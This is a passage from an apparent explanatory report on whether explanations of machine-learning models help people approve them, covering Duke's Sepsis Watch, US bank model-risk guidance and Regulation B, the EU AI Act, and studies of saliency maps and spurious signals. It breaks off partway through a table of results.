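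Other data scientists describe similar pressure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science* (Wang, Weisz and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 20 of them at IBM. One said clients "will never buy" a deep-learning model unless the team can clearly explain what it means. Another, who worked in healthcare, said hospitals preferred a model from the published literature even when the team's own model was better. That preference may be reasonable, since other experts have at least reviewed the published model.

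A third interviewee persuaded people with stories about individual customers, such as a 25-year-old who ran in the same park every month and therefore bought more running shoes. Listeners would reply, "We trust you." A story like this is even weaker evidence than a feature list, because the builder chooses the customer and almost any model will predict at least one customer correctly for a sensible reason.

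### What a plausible explanation is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much an approver should learn from a feature list that looks right. Suppose 100 candidate models come up for approval and 20 have a serious flaw. The list looks plausible for 90% of the sound models and 70% of the flawed ones. The approver can also order a test on new data, which 90% of the sound models and 20% of the flawed ones pass.

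| What the approver sees | Sound models | Flawed models | Chance that the model is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| A plausible list | 72 | 14 | 14/86 = 16% |
| A pass in the test | 72 | 4 | 4/76 = 5% |
| An implausible list | 8 | 6 | 6/14 = 43% |
| A failure in the test | 8 | 16 | 16/24 = 67% |

The plausible list barely changes the approver's position, while the test removes most of the risk. Yet sound models do equally well on both. The difference lies in how often flawed models get through, as the general rule makes clear:

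odds that the model is sound, after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if sound ÷ chance of the result if flawed)

The odds start at 4 to 1. A plausible list multiplies them by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, which gives roughly 5 to 1. A pass in the test multiplies the starting odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which gives 18 to 1.

Nobody knows how often flawed models produce plausible feature lists, but there are good reasons to expect that they often do. Business experts usually help choose the data, so they already believe in most of the available features. Many serious flaws also leave the list unchanged, such as a badly chosen threshold, deleted difficult cases, or poor performance in a small group of customers. If DeltaTribe's model had been right about 3% of flagged customers instead of 30%, platform use could still have topped its list.

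An implausible list is more useful, because 43% of models with one are flawed, compared with 20% of all models. Daniel argued this information away. If arguments like his persuade approvers to accept half of the models with implausible lists, whether or not the models are sound, approvers will accept 76 sound models and 17 flawed ones, so 18% of the accepted models will be flawed. If approvers accept all the models with implausible lists, the figure returns to 20%, the same as if nobody had checked the lists.

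Choosing the best of several charts also makes it weaker evidence, even when nobody intends to mislead. Suppose a builder makes three versions of the list, each with an independent chance of looking plausible, and presents the best. About 97% of flawed models will then have a plausible list, so seeing one leaves the chance of a flaw at nearly 20%. An approver should therefore ask how many versions the builder made, and write down which features they expect before seeing any of them.

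A list still helps a little after a good test. If the two checks' errors are independent, a model that passes the test has a 5% chance of being flawed, and one that passes both has about a 4% chance. An organisation could estimate its own rates by including models with known faults in its reviews and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Weak evidence may also be enough for a small decision. DeltaTribe's analysts approved a pilot where the likely result of a mistake was an unnecessary call to a customer. AutoServe risked more, because dealers who received bad leads might not renew their contracts. But it had a safer option than the one it refused. It could have scored new leads in secret, sent them out as usual and waited to see which ones dealers financed. This would have tested the model on the outcome AutoServe cared about.

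### Sepsis Watch: approval without explanations

Duke University Hospital launched Sepsis Watch without explanations after a silent trial of this kind. The model warns emergency department staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure and death. *The Human Body is a Black Box*, by its builders Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), reports that they made no deliberate effort to explain its output, because experts often disagree about which patients have sepsis and the standard treatment is the same whatever the cause. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that clinical leaders were willing to give up interpretability for better performance, especially a higher share of correct alerts.

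The model calculates a risk score for each patient every hour. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team monitors a tablet that shows patients who score above 60% in red. The nurse phones the emergency physician, who decides whether to treat. About 20% of patients above that threshold have sepsis, a lower precision than the 30% that disappointed DeltaTribe. Duke could accept this because a missed case can be fatal, while a false alert only leads to an extra phone call.

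The nurse screens the alerts first because a previous warning system sent its alerts directly to clinicians, more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of them. Only the physician can make the diagnosis.

The team gave clinicians several kinds of evidence that the model worked at their own hospital. It compared the model with existing methods on Duke's records, then tested it on six later months of emergency visits. For three months before launch, the system ran silently on live data while four clinicians who had helped design it watched the results. The team presented individual cases at staff meetings, including the model's failures. It also wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, similar to a drug label, with a warning against using the model in intensive care and a note that the model's scores come without explanations.

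After the launch in November 2018, staff from the innovation team trained nurses one to one during their shifts, and a committee of clinical and technical leaders met every month to deal with complaints. The team had registered a clinical trial in advance, set targets for improvement and discussed turning the system off if it missed them. An outside board monitored safety. Targets set beforehand give an approver grounds to withdraw the model, unlike a feature list, which doesn't commit its makers to anything.

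Sendak and colleagues, who built the model, believe that clinicians may have relied on it too much at first and adjusted with experience. Members of the same group found a more mixed picture when they interviewed eight nurses and seven emergency physicians, four of whom had helped to develop the system (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020, *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*). The nurses trusted the system more as they saw its predictions come true. The physicians were less convinced, and one knew of at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch.

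Some physicians also asked the nurses why the model rated a patient who didn't look septic as high risk, and the nurses couldn't tell them. One physician suspected that the model was just reacting to orders for blood cultures, a test for infection, and could "bet you money" that ordering one would bring a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later.

This suspicion had a basis, because the model's inputs include actions that clinicians may take when they already suspect sepsis, such as giving antibiotics. According to Sendak and colleagues, including these inputs improved the model's performance. A model like this can do well on past records partly by detecting the doctors' concern, in which case the call adds little. Overall accuracy figures wouldn't reveal this, but a feature attribution might have. The team could also have checked for it by counting only the alerts that came before a clinician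 had acted. It eventually solved part of the problem by no longer requiring nurses to call when a physician had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis.

### Should a pilot replace the explanation?

Sendak and colleagues compare their model to a laboratory test. Doctors rely on blood results without knowing exactly how the laboratory produced them, because they know how often the test is wrong and because regulators check it. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) makes the same argument, that many clinicians care more about whether a validated system performs well than about how it reaches its answers.

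Validation has to be local, because a model that works in one place can fail in another. More than half of US hospitals use a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. An explanation of how the model weighs its inputs would look the same in all of these hospitals, so it couldn't show how well the model would work in any one of them.

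Sepsis Watch has performed better at new sites. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, 2025). Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it scored the patient with sepsis higher 91% to 96% of the time, depending on the site. Several of the model's builders took part in the study. According to *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review of sepsis treatment, such results remain uncommon.

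Even this test used old records. In STAT News' *This Ohio Health System Tested an AI Tool to Predict Sepsis* (2025), the researcher Weissman says that live data come from "totally different" sources, and that nobody yet knows enough about how early alerts change doctors' decisions or patients' outcomes. A silent trial can test the model on live data, but measuring its effect on decisions and outcomes requires a pilot in which people act on the predictions.

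*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) reports that deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced a model. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could account for some of the fall. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Ohio, based its approval decision on a live study. In *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes*, MetroHealth's research informatics director, Tarabichi, says that after five months the benefits were clear enough that withholding the alerts from any emergency patient seemed unethical.

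A pilot needs a comparison group as well as a good measure of success. If DeltaTribe calls a flagged customer who then stays, either the call worked or the prediction was wrong. To tell these apart, DeltaTribe would have to leave a random selection of flagged customers uncalled and compare the two groups' cancellation rates.

The measure used to judge a model can also mislead, because a model could meet its target without saving lives. Duke aimed to complete a set of sepsis treatment steps that US hospitals must report on. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *2018 Impact Report* states that the hospital doubled its compliance with the three-hour steps after Sepsis Watch went live. But CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* describes research in which compliance with these steps was not associated with lower mortality after the researchers adjusted for differences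 between patients.

Many researchers still think that clinicians need explanations. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) calls the lack of them one of the main barriers to adoption and argues that healthcare professionals must be able to understand and verify a model's logic. Sepsis Watch shows that a model can be adopted without explanations, at least where a physician makes the final decision and the team has years to win people over. An approver without those conditions may need an explanation more. But *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, warns against substituting one kind of evidence for another. An explanation's medical plausibility, its faithfulness to the model, the model's accuracy and its benefit to patients each need separate evaluation.

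The most serious objection to relying on pilots is that they can miss rare failures. If a failure affects a proportion p of cases, the chance that a pilot of n cases contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Duke's emergency department received about 40,000 adult visits in six months of 2018. A pilot of that size has only a 2% chance of containing no cases of a failure that affects one visit in 10,000, but a 67% chance if the failure affects one in 100,000. In a pilot with 1,000 customers, even a one-in-10,000 failure would be absent 90% of the time.

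Staff also have to recognise failures, and they can easily overlook a patient for whom the model should have raised an alert but didn't. Some failures appear only after a pilot ends. A lender may wait years to learn which borrowers default, and a pilot run while interest rates are low won't show how the model performs when they rise.

An explanation can sometimes reveal a fault before it causes harm. For example, engineers saw from heatmaps that their model for detecting raised cheeks was relying on the mouth. An explanation can also help the team decide what to test. An approver who learned that Sepsis Watch gave great weight to blood cultures could ask for its results on patients whose doctors had not yet ordered any, instead of waiting for enough complaints from a pilot.

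## What do banking and AI rules expect an explanation to show?

DeltaTribe's analysts agreed to a pilot at the end of an hour-long meeting. A large American bank would normally put a comparable model through a formal review by people who did not help build it. Explanations can help these reviewers, but other rules require explanations for loan officers and refused applicants, who need different information.

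| Who needs the explanation | What this person must be able to do | What the explanation has to show | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Understand the refusal, then contest it or apply again | Which factors decided this case | US Regulation B; EU data protection law; Article 86 of the EU AI Act |
| Loan officer | Follow, question or override a score | When the model is likely to be wrong | Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act |
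| Independent reviewer | Approve, restrict or reject the model | Whether the design makes sense and where it breaks down | US guidance on model risk |

Meeting one of these three needs can leave the others unmet, even though people often call all three "explainability". If the lender accurately tells an applicant that late payments were the main reason it refused her a loan, she knows what counted against her. But the loan officer still doesn't know whether the model overestimates the risk of people with records like hers, and the reviewer still doesn't know how often the model is right.

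### How a bank reviews a model

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, was the main American text on these reviews for 15 years. The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. Even an accurate model carries this risk if, for example, a bank builds it for mortgages and then uses it for credit cards.

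The guiding principle is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. These reviewers need the right incentives (no stake in the result), competence (enough skill to examine the model) and influence (enough authority to make its developers respond). AutoServe's staff had the influence to refuse a neural network. They objected to its numbers and its opacity, but not to the deletion of the borderline cases, which a competent reviewer would have questioned.

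The guidance also warns against relying on a model's business users to challenge it. They are less likely to question a result that benefits them and may assume a model is safe because its results look favourable. A sales team, for instance, will probably complain sooner about a model that refuses too many applicants than about one that approves too many.

The review has three parts. One is assessing conceptual soundness, where reviewers ask whether the model's design, data and assumptions make sense. They compare the model with alternative approaches, change its inputs slightly to see whether the output jumps, and try extreme values. Explanations are most useful in this part. A reviewer who noticed the odd pattern in Davis and colleagues' network, where only middling values of one feature raised the risk, could ask the builder to explain it and check whether it also appears in newer loans.

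Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. One form of it, back-testing, uses a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Suppose the lender's model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, and so predicts 40 defaults. If borrowers default independently of one another, chance alone will move the total by a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 6.2

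About 95% of the time, the total should therefore fall between 28 and 52. If 60 borrowers default, the model has probably underestimated the risk. In a recession many borrowers default together, so the realistic range is wider, and the reviewer has to judge whether a high total reflects a flaw in the model or the state of the economy. Feature attributions would look the same whether 40 borrowers defaulted or 60.

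Defaults can take years to appear, so the guidance recommends "early warning" measures that start soon after launch. For example, a lender might track the share of borrowers who miss their first payment.

Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. It includes benchmarking, in which the bank compares the model's outputs with those of another model and investigates any differences. Close agreement is evidence for the model, but the guidance warns against taking too much comfort from it. Two models trained on the same faulty data could agree perfectly and both be wrong.

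Monitoring also covers overrides, where staff ignore or change the model's output. If staff override a model often, or if their changes consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision. Tracking overrides gives the bank a record of where experienced staff disagree with the model and who turns out to be right. For a credit model, however, the record is incomplete, because if an officer refuses someone the model would have approved, the bank never learns whether that person would have repaid.

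### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the three parts of the review, but changes much of the detail.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of conceptual soundness | Documentation, testing, published research and comparison with other approaches | Documentation and testing, with "interpretability measures" or benchmarking as practical options for some models |
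| Banks covered | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Use before validation | Possible where a lack of data or another limitation prevents validation | Possible in certain circumstances, such as an urgent business need |
| Overrides by staff | Banks should track and analyse them | No specific advice |
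| Force | Banks should make their policies consistent with it | Supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The reference to interpretability measures suits models such as neural networks, which learn patterns from data without starting from a theory of why people default. With no theory to check, a reviewer can examine those patterns instead. The guidance doesn't specify a method or set a quality standard for explanations, and it offers benchmarking as an alternative. A bank could therefore approve a complex model without using feature attributions.

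American guidance on explanations became less specific overall. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the model-risk booklet in the agency's handbook for examiners. According to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), that booklet called for banks to determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use, and for examiners to check whether a bank's risk ratings took explainability into account. SR 26-2 has no equivalent of either instruction.

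The new guidance is not enforceable, but supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. The change may matter more inside the bank, because effective challenge depends on reviewers having influence, and a reviewer who wants to delay a launch can no longer argue that supervisors will criticise the bank for ignoring the guidance.

Banks that use a model before validating it should explain its limitations to the people concerned and consider controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. For example, a lender might let a new model score only small loans and have an officer check every refusal. This resembles a pilot, but the bank may be starting early because of commercial pressure rather than to collect evidence.

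The exclusion covers generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The guidance still covers a credit model built from decision trees, but not a language model that turns its scores into written reasons. The agencies still expect banks to set suitable controls for the excluded tools. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that examiners will still ask banks how they test and challenge generative AI, without a framework that defines a good answer. In April the OCC said that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

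### Reasons for a refused applicant

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

The lender still has some freedom in choosing the reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts comparisons either with the average applicant or with applicants who only just passed, and the two can give different answers. Suppose a scoring formula gives an applicant 30 points for income and 20 for payment history:

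| | Income | Payment history | Main reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 30 | 20 | |
| Average of all applicants | 40 | 25 | Income, 10 points short |
| Average of those who just passed | 32 | 30 | Payment history, 10 points short |

Both reasons are faithful to the formula, so the lender can't choose which to send by checking faithfulness. The comparison with people who barely passed is probably more useful to someone who wants to apply again. Neither reason helps a reviewer much, since a lender could get reasons just as easily from a badly designed formula.

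The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, has warned lenders that they must give "specific and accurate reasons" for refusing credit even when they use complex AI, as InvestmentNews' *Explaining the unexplainable* reports. The regulation itself imposes this duty, with or without the warning. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes: removing liability for disparate impact, narrowing the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricting special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these concerns the reasons for a refusal.

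The removal of disparate-impact liability does affect the review of models, because banks now have one less legal reason to compare outcomes across groups. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral, such as one based on postcode, disproportionately harms a protected group. The reasons given to individual applicants rarely reveal it. Every refused applicant from one district could receive an accurate reason without knowing that the model refused people from that district more often. A reviewer can find the pattern by comparing groups. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments that the CFPB received on its rule opposed it.

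European applicants have a right to an explanation under data protection law. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided "meaningful information about the logic involved", and another asked the EU's highest court what the company had to disclose.

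The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, says the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does.

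The words "actually applied" suggest that a plausible explanation isn't enough if it doesn't match the model. A language model that guesses at the reasons from the applicant's details, as in the test by Geng and colleagues, would probably fail this standard. Customers can't detect such a mismatch, so someone else has to check.

Companies can't refuse an explanation simply by citing trade secrets. They must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court may therefore receive a fuller explanation than the customer.

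### Oversight and explanation under the EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI for assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. A bank that builds its own credit model can be both.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must include the system's accuracy, its known risks, and any features that help explain its output. Putting error rates and explanations in the same document is sensible because a loan officer needs both.

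Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limitations, watch for unexpected behaviour, and disregard or override its output. These people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically.

A feature attribution meets only part of this need, because it shows why a score is high but not whether it is too high. The officer would learn more from a warning that the model overestimates risk for people whose late payments all date from a single illness. The provider can find this weakness only by testing the model on that group.

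Awareness of automation bias is also difficult to prove. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming this psychological tendency in legislation. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but an officer who has read it may still accept every score. The bank could test for this by planting a few wrong scores.

Article 86 entitles affected people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit assessment.

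Article 86 could help applicants whose cases a person decides with the help of a model, because it covers decisions a deployer takes "on the basis of the output", whereas the EU's data protection rules on automated decisions focus on those made solely by automated processing. According to a more sceptical assessment published by AlgoSoc, the new right may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the existing data protection right. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

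The dates changed in July 2026, when the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for Annex III uses such as credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

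The delay happened partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk also moved to the later dates. The amending law did not postpone Article 86, so the right formally applies already, but it depends on a high-risk category whose rules don't yet apply.

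The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new dates, unless the design of those systems later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A customer whom a private bank refuses in December 2026 would therefore have a doubtful claim under Article 86, and the data protection right is a safer basis. The exemption also gives banks a reason to launch systems before December 2027 and then avoid major redesigns, even those that would make the model easier to oversee.

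### Supervisors' doubts about explanations

Supervisors generally want banks to be able to explain the models they use for important decisions, but some doubt that current methods are good enough. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidance from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States in a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, though the views are their own. They found that most of the guidance implied a need for explanations without mentioning explainability.

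Explanations from methods such as SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals can be unstable or unfaithful to the model. There is also no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete, so a bank can't set a minimum score for explanations as it can for default predictions.

Some existing requirements favour plausibility over accuracy. The paper cites Dutch supervisors, who point to a rule that the estimates banks use to calculate their required capital must be "plausible and intuitive". A complex model may give an estimate that is unintuitive but better than a traditional one.

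Banks can find it harder to understand models they buy. In a UK survey, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from other companies. Guidance in the United Arab Emirates requires a firm to fully understand such a model before treating it as fit for purpose. The Federal Reserve and OCC were more flexible in 2011, letting banks rely more on sensitivity tests and benchmarking. The Emirati rule gives suppliers a strong reason to disclose more, but it could exclude a bought model that performs well in every test.

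Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could sometimes allow a complex model that falls slightly short of their standards for explanation, provided that it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. Developers might have to show the improvement in a range of scenarios with very different inputs. XGBoost outperformed logistic regression on the LendingClub loans, for example, but the lender would also need to know whether it would still do so in a recession. A bank gains from a low estimate of risk when a model calculates its required capital, so supervisors could limit the kinds of loan such models cover or set a minimum for the estimate.

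In return, the bank would have to accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, closer monitoring, more human oversight and automatic stops for extreme conditions. Human oversight is the least convincing of these substitutes for an explanation, because an officer who can't tell why a score is high may also be unable to tell when it is wrong. An automatic stop can work without anyone understanding the model, as long as the bank has chosen the right warning signs.

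## Do explanations expose dangerous flaws or hide them?

Explanations have exposed dangerous flaws that accuracy tests missed, but they have also made flawed models look safe. They work best when a reviewer already suspects the flaw or can recognise it on sight, and are much less reliable at revealing flaws nobody has thought of. A builder can also choose an explanation that leaves out a known flaw.

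### The asthma rule

The best-known success comes from a project in the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the rest treated as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of records, the networks gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived in 86% of pairs, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

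The team also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules. It produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* recounts that when the team asked the doctors about this, the doctors said the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma so dangerous that they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds in a lecture that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

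The rule therefore described the past correctly, but using it to decide admissions would have been dangerous. A hospital that followed it might have sent asthma patients home without the treatment that had kept them alive. Testing on more old records would not have revealed the danger, because asthma patients had done well in those records too, so a model that rated them as low risk would have scored better.

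The team inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern because the rules had, but nobody found it in the networks directly. The team could have repaired the networks, for example by retraining them without the asthma feature, but rejected them because it couldn't tell what else they had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned to send them home. The team instead chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but could be corrected by changing a single weight.

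So a readable model trained on the same data exposed the flaw, not an explanation of the model that the hospitals might have used. An approver can use this method with little effort by asking for a readable model trained on the same records, even when the plan is to deploy a complex one.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a readable model that was also accurate. They trained it on some of the old records, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a small chart for each of a few pairs of features:

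log-odds of death = constant + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of dying and the chance of surviving. A risk of 10% corresponds to about −2.2. If asthma contributes −0.3 for a patient who would otherwise be at that level, the total falls to −2.5, a risk of 7.6%. A doctor who thinks this is backwards can change the contribution to +0.3, which raises the risk to 13%. The rest of the model stays the same, and anyone can see what the doctor changed.

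On these records, the readable model slightly outperformed the complex methods in the comparison, ranking pairs of patients correctly 85.7% of the time against 84.6% for random forests, which combine many decision trees. It found the asthma pattern again and showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which the original team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early or aggressive treatment explains these patterns too, but they recommend investigating before anyone edits the model. Some surprising patterns are real discoveries, which experts would lose if they deleted every pattern that surprised them.

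Whether a pattern counts as a flaw also depends on what the model is for. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the same pneumonia model as good for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and asthma patients do well with that care. The curve for asthma looks the same in both uses, so a reviewer has to know how hospitals treat these patients and what decision the model will influence.

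### The husky and the wolf

*Why Should I Trust You?* tested whether explanations could lead people to distrust a bad model. The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to label any animal on a snowy background a wolf.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that told huskies from wolves. The classifier got two wrong, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same predictions with LIME explanations, which marked the parts of each image that had influenced the output.

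| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier to work in the real world | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cause | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the conditions were favourable. Snow is easy to see, and almost half of the students had guessed the problem unaided. The ten examples included both of the errors that reveal it. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the same photographs twice without explanations, so some students might have changed their minds anyway. And because nobody judged a good classifier, we can't tell whether the explanations made the students better at telling good classifiers from bad ones or just more critical.

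A less famous experiment in the same paper does compare a worse model with a better one. Both classified texts as being about Christianity or atheism. The worse model learned from raw newsgroup posts and relied partly on authors' names and message headers. The better one learned from posts with many of these clues removed.

| | Accuracy on other newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
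| Classifier trained on the raw posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Classifier trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

An approver who looked only at the usual test would have chosen the worse classifier. Online workers with no machine learning expertise saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and were good at picking the better one. Other workers then improved the worse classifier by marking words it should ignore. Each chain of workers took about 11 minutes to complete three rounds of this.

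These results are better evidence than the husky photographs that explanations can help someone choose a model, but they depend on the flaw being obvious. Anyone can see that an author's name is irrelevant to the subject of a text, while far fewer people could say whether a particular shadow on an X-ray is related to arthritis.

### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

For images, a reviewer usually sees a heatmap, also called a saliency map, like the one that led engineers to the mouth in the raised-cheek model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used two simple tests to check whether these maps reflect the model at all.

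One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys everything the network learned, so a faithful saliency map should change completely. Maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. Two other methods, the plain gradient and GradCAM, passed the test.

In the other test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels for the training images. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had learned to recognise digits.

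A saliency map can look sensible even when the network has learned nothing. Some methods score each input by multiplying it by its gradient, which measures how much the output changes when that input changes slightly. For the model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradients are the weights w₁ and w₂, so the scores are w₁x₁ and w₂x₂. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel has the value zero, so only the digit's pixels can have nonzero scores, whatever the weights are. A reviewer who sees the digit highlighted may conclude that the network used the right part of the picture, when the highlighted shape came from the picture itself.

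Adebayo and colleagues make the same point with an edge detector, which traces the outlines of objects without any trained model. Its pictures closely resemble some of the heatmaps. Randomizing the model's weights did change the scores from methods that multiply by the input, but mainly by switching them between positive and negative. The outline of a bird was still visible, so someone judging by eye could easily have missed the change.

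Later work has qualified these results without overturning them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. Failing a sanity check is therefore a reason to distrust a method on tasks like the one tested, but it doesn't prove that the method never works.

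Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new kind of image model and found that randomizing the weights changed the maps considerably. But passing the test doesn't show that a method's maps are meaningful, because a method that drew a different meaningless pattern for every set of weights would also pass.

### Flaws that nobody suspects

An explanation map can depend on the model and still not reveal a flaw to a reviewer. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied spurious signals, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to the task. They cite a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Such a model can do well in tests at one hospital and fail at another.

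They planted signals of this kind in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. One signal was a hospital tag in the image, another was a pattern of stripes, and a third was a blurred background. Each appeared only in images from one class, such as X-rays of children before puberty. To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes, and calculated

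score = share of those images that the model now places in the linked class

They counted a model as faulty if the score was above 0.85 and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every signal.

On images with the tag, the heatmaps of faulty models highlighted it, but so did many heatmaps of sound models. The researchers scored how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For dogs, faulty models scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the method, and sound models between 0.73 and 0.81, so a reviewer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it. The gap was wider for hand X-rays, where faulty models scored 0.65 to 0.81 and sound models 0.46 to 0.61. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

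The researchers also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some of them knew which spurious signals might be present. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, with warning |
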